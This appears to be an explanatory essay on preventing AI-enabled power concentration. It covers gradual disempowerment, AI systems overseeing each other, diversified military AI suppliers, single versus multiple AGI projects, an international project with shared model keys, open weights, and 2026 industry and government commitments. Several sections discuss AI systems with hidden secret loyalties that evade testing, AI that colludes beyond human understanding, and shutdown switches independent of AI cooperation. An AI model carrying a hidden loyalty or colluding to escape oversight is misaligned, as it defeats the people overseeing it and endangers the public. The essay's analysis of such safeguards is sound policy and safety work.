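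Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough, since another can take its place. Governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, for example by agreeing on common limits. He adds that processes like this can be good, because companies competing to provide better safety regulation might protect people whichever company was ahead.

### Would people let this happen?

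Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse. But people respond to new technology based on how they think it will affect them, and may do so before it arrives. Customers who believe a sound bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might strike, riot or elect governments that ban it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because the expectation of a technological singularity would cause it.

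This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the natural result of current trends, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when they had the most power but the least evidence of harm. Critch's stories suggest why they might not. In the fastest version, automated organisations give people free houses and food, and governments see little reason to act.

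Another objection is that people don't need jobs to keep their influence. They could own shares in automated companies, or governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. Looking after people might also cost too little to put those who pay for it at a serious disadvantage. Suppose most investors reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer than at the start, the group is about 6,900 times richer and would still have much of its influence.

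The calculation includes only the cost of looking after people, but keeping them in charge also takes time. If managers need an hour to approve a deal that their AI can make in a minute, a competitor without managers can make about 60 deals while they make one. Share ownership may therefore keep people rich without letting them decide much. Most people own few shares, though, so they would depend on governments that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

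A third objection is that AI systems that served their owners faithfully would warn them. If a company's AI advisers could see that the production web was going to kill everyone, they would say so, and the directors would want to prevent it. If the systems really are faithful, extinction is much less likely, and it is hard to see how all of Critch's stories could happen. But even after a warning, a company that stops alone loses its business to one that continues. The warning has to reach governments, because only they can stop all the companies at once, and they have to trust each other enough to act.

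These objections are weaker against the milder form of disempowerment than against extinction. People may notice that they are losing influence and still accept it because each step makes them richer.

### AI systems that check each other

Most proposals for dividing control aim to leave no person or AI system unchecked. Evans and colleagues want government AI systems with different built-in values, such as transparency, equity and due process, to check the AI used by companies and by other parts of government. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software discriminates. A court's AI might decide whether the executive's method of assessing risk is constitutional. Companies' systems would check the government's in turn. Without government AI systems, they warn, financial regulators will rely on graduates with spreadsheets to investigate trading systems that can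 collude in ways people cannot follow.

People will need AI to supervise AI. But if a court and the executive buy the same base model, their systems may make the same mistakes or share the same secret loyalty, even if the court owns its system. To supervise independently, the court needs a system from a different developer, its own computing power and staff who understand the results. These cost money, and decisions would take longer when the two systems produced conflicting legal conclusions.

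The court also needs others to obey its rulings. If the executive commands the automated police and army, the court's AI can prove that an order is unconstitutional but cannot stop them from carrying it out.

### Several suppliers and wider access

In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several companies and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armies could put different officers in command of different groups of weapons, or require several officials to approve each large operation. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

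Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving its systems a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 5 per cent. With five equal suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23 per cent, but the chance that most of the army is compromised falls to about 1 in 860.

Whether an army is safer buying AI systems from five suppliers than from one depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Five suppliers are far safer if the plotter needs more than half, but more dangerous if a fifth is enough because the other systems would do nothing. The army therefore has to train its systems to resist a coup, as well as buy them from different companies. The suppliers must also be independent. Forethought notes that if they all used one project's AI to design their products, that project might subvert them all.

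Forethought would also share access to the best AI, according to what it can do:

- The public would get help with strategy and general office work, or at least all political parties, auditors and many employees would.
- People who protect critical systems would get cyber capabilities before anyone else.
- Employees and auditors would get the AI that does AI research, so that executives could not use it to hide a secret loyalty.
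- Several parts of government would oversee military research, but few people would be able to use it.

Sharing access to AI systems does little to spread control if one group has nearly all the computing power. An opposition party with 100 copies of the best AI strategist is at a disadvantage against a president with a million.

Forethought recommends that companies have different teams handle different stages of training, several people review the code, and auditors inspect the training data. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that later checks would show whether anyone had altered it. These measures slow research, which gives executives a respectable reason to drop them.

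Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects some to last because other people would have to agree to the change. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with a supplier without the supplier's agreement. Safeguards might also stop people who would never plan a coup but might take an easy opportunity to seize power. That is plausible for company executives, but a contract protects much less against a head of state, who could put heavy pressure on the supplier.

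### One project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western AI companies into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares this with leaving them separate.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would face less pressure to neglect safety. But governments could also reduce that pressure by regulating several companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies have reasons to expose each other's failures and to sell products that customers trust.

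The effect of pooling chips on the race with China is unclear. It might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which could let the project slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to pause the project when the danger was greatest.

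It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. Thieves would have fewer places to attack, and the government could help protect the project. But it would be a more valuable target, and with enough staff and buildings it could offer more ways in than several small projects.

Forethought is more confident about power. Separate companies have to compete for sales to survive, so they give customers access to their best systems. A single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing business, and fewer people outside it would have the expertise to expose any wrongdoing. It would probably also be closer to the president, whose limited attention would otherwise be divided among several companies. The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could also reverse that policy.

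Forethought is very unsure whether a single AI project would be better than several, but its best guess is that merging them would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This seems right as long as the companies stay close in capability. But if progress accelerated enough during an intelligence explosion for one company to pull far ahead of the others, the public would face a single dominant project anyway, without the oversight that a planned merger might have included.

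### An international project

An international project would be meant to slow the race to AGI without giving one country all the power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether, after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If so, the people who set the project's voting rules might unknowingly be deciding how the world is governed.

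Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models, meaning those whose training takes more than 10²⁷ operations in total. A private company would do the project's work under contract.

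The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them. The eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, which would bring the founders' total to 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision. In one version of the proposal, six of the nine founders would also have to agree.

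The proposal gives the smaller members more power through hardware than through votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member knows one point on the line. A member can learn nothing about the secret from one point, but any two members can draw the line and find the secret. With a suitable curve instead of a line, it would take six members.

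This protects a stored model, but a model has to be whole to run, so the members would still have to stop whoever operated the data centre from copying it or giving it secret orders. The shutdown switches create a different problem, because a country with less than 2 per cent of the votes could stop the whole project. An enemy would need to threaten or bribe only one founder.

It is also unclear why the United States would join. Forethought suggests that the United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and that the other countries could threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival. These threats would be more credible if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close, but a country that expected to win the race would have more to lose by sharing.

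*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes this research as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. The proposal's author has become more hesitant about it because they now think that a software explosion may be fairly mild and that companies may solve alignment because customers want it. If both are true, there is less need for a monopoly to slow AI down.

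### Open weights

Developers can divide control more simply by letting anyone download their models. They then can't withdraw or retrain the copies people already have, or charge more for them. Researchers can also study the model without permission. Open weights therefore remove the base model as a chokepoint, but the chips needed to run a million copies of it remain one.

Published models are less useful against secret loyalties than they seem, because a developer can publish a model without its training data. Lamerton and Roger found a hidden loyalty in the training data that testers had missed when they questioned the model.

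However, nobody can take an open model back. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so if it can help design a biological weapon, anyone who downloads it can get that help. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing only models whose dangers they understand, after defenders have had time to prepare. But then the public would always have weaker models than the developers, and open models were already about four months behind in 2026.

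### What makes writers prefer fewer or more projects

Dividing AI development among more projects spreads power, but it makes the projects harder to coordinate and protect. They also race each other and give criminals more models to steal or misuse. Writers who agree on these tradeoffs can still reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions.

| Assumption | Number of projects it favours |
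|---|---|
| The greatest danger is that a rushed project loses control of its AI | Fewer |
| A small group with a stolen model could kill millions of people | Fewer |
| The leader would use a longer lead to slow down | Fewer |
| The greatest danger is a coup or a lasting dictatorship | More |
| Governments can regulate several competing companies | More |
| A powerful central project would ignore the limits on it | More |
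| Rival countries would respond to a merger by racing harder | More |

The most important disagreement may be about how far to trust governments. The case for a single government project is strongest if governments are bad at regulating other organisations but good at restraining themselves, and there is little evidence that they combine the two. Someone who trusts a government to run a project responsibly probably also thinks it can regulate five companies, which weakens the case for merging them. Those who think it can do neither have reason to fear both a central project and an unregulated race.

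Gradual disempowerment complicates the choice between one project and several. More projects would mean more competition, which drives people out of decisions in Critch's stories. A single project could keep people involved even if this slowed it down. But its leaders would decide which people, and if they chose only themselves, everyone else would still lose influence.

Some measures help whichever side is right. Outside auditors, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and rules that require several people to approve dangerous uses would make each project safer, whether there is one or several. These measures are much easier to introduce before anyone has a decisive lead.

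### What companies and governments have adopted

A measure limits a company's leaders only if someone else can find out what they are doing and stop them, and the leaders cannot cancel the measure. Few measures adopted by October 2026 meet all these conditions.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. This is the most useful of the new commitments for guarding against a company's own leaders, because evaluators who work inside a company might discover a secret loyalty or an unreleased model that outsiders would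 never see. But evaluators can only report what they find unless the company has also agreed to stop when told to, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee can restrain a chief executive if the directors are independent and can dismiss the executive, but it does much less if the chief executive controls the board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

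The accord does not restrain the president either. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An official appointed by the president may be able to restrain a company, but is poorly placed to stop the president from demanding loyal AI systems from all six. For this reason, Forethought's proposals would involve the legislature, the courts and more than one political party.

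Laws are harder for companies to escape than voluntary commitments, because a chief executive cannot cancel them. New York's law on the most capable AI models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026. But registration only identifies who is building these models. To stop a chief executive from misusing one, officials would also need to know what was happening inside the company and have the power to intervene in time.
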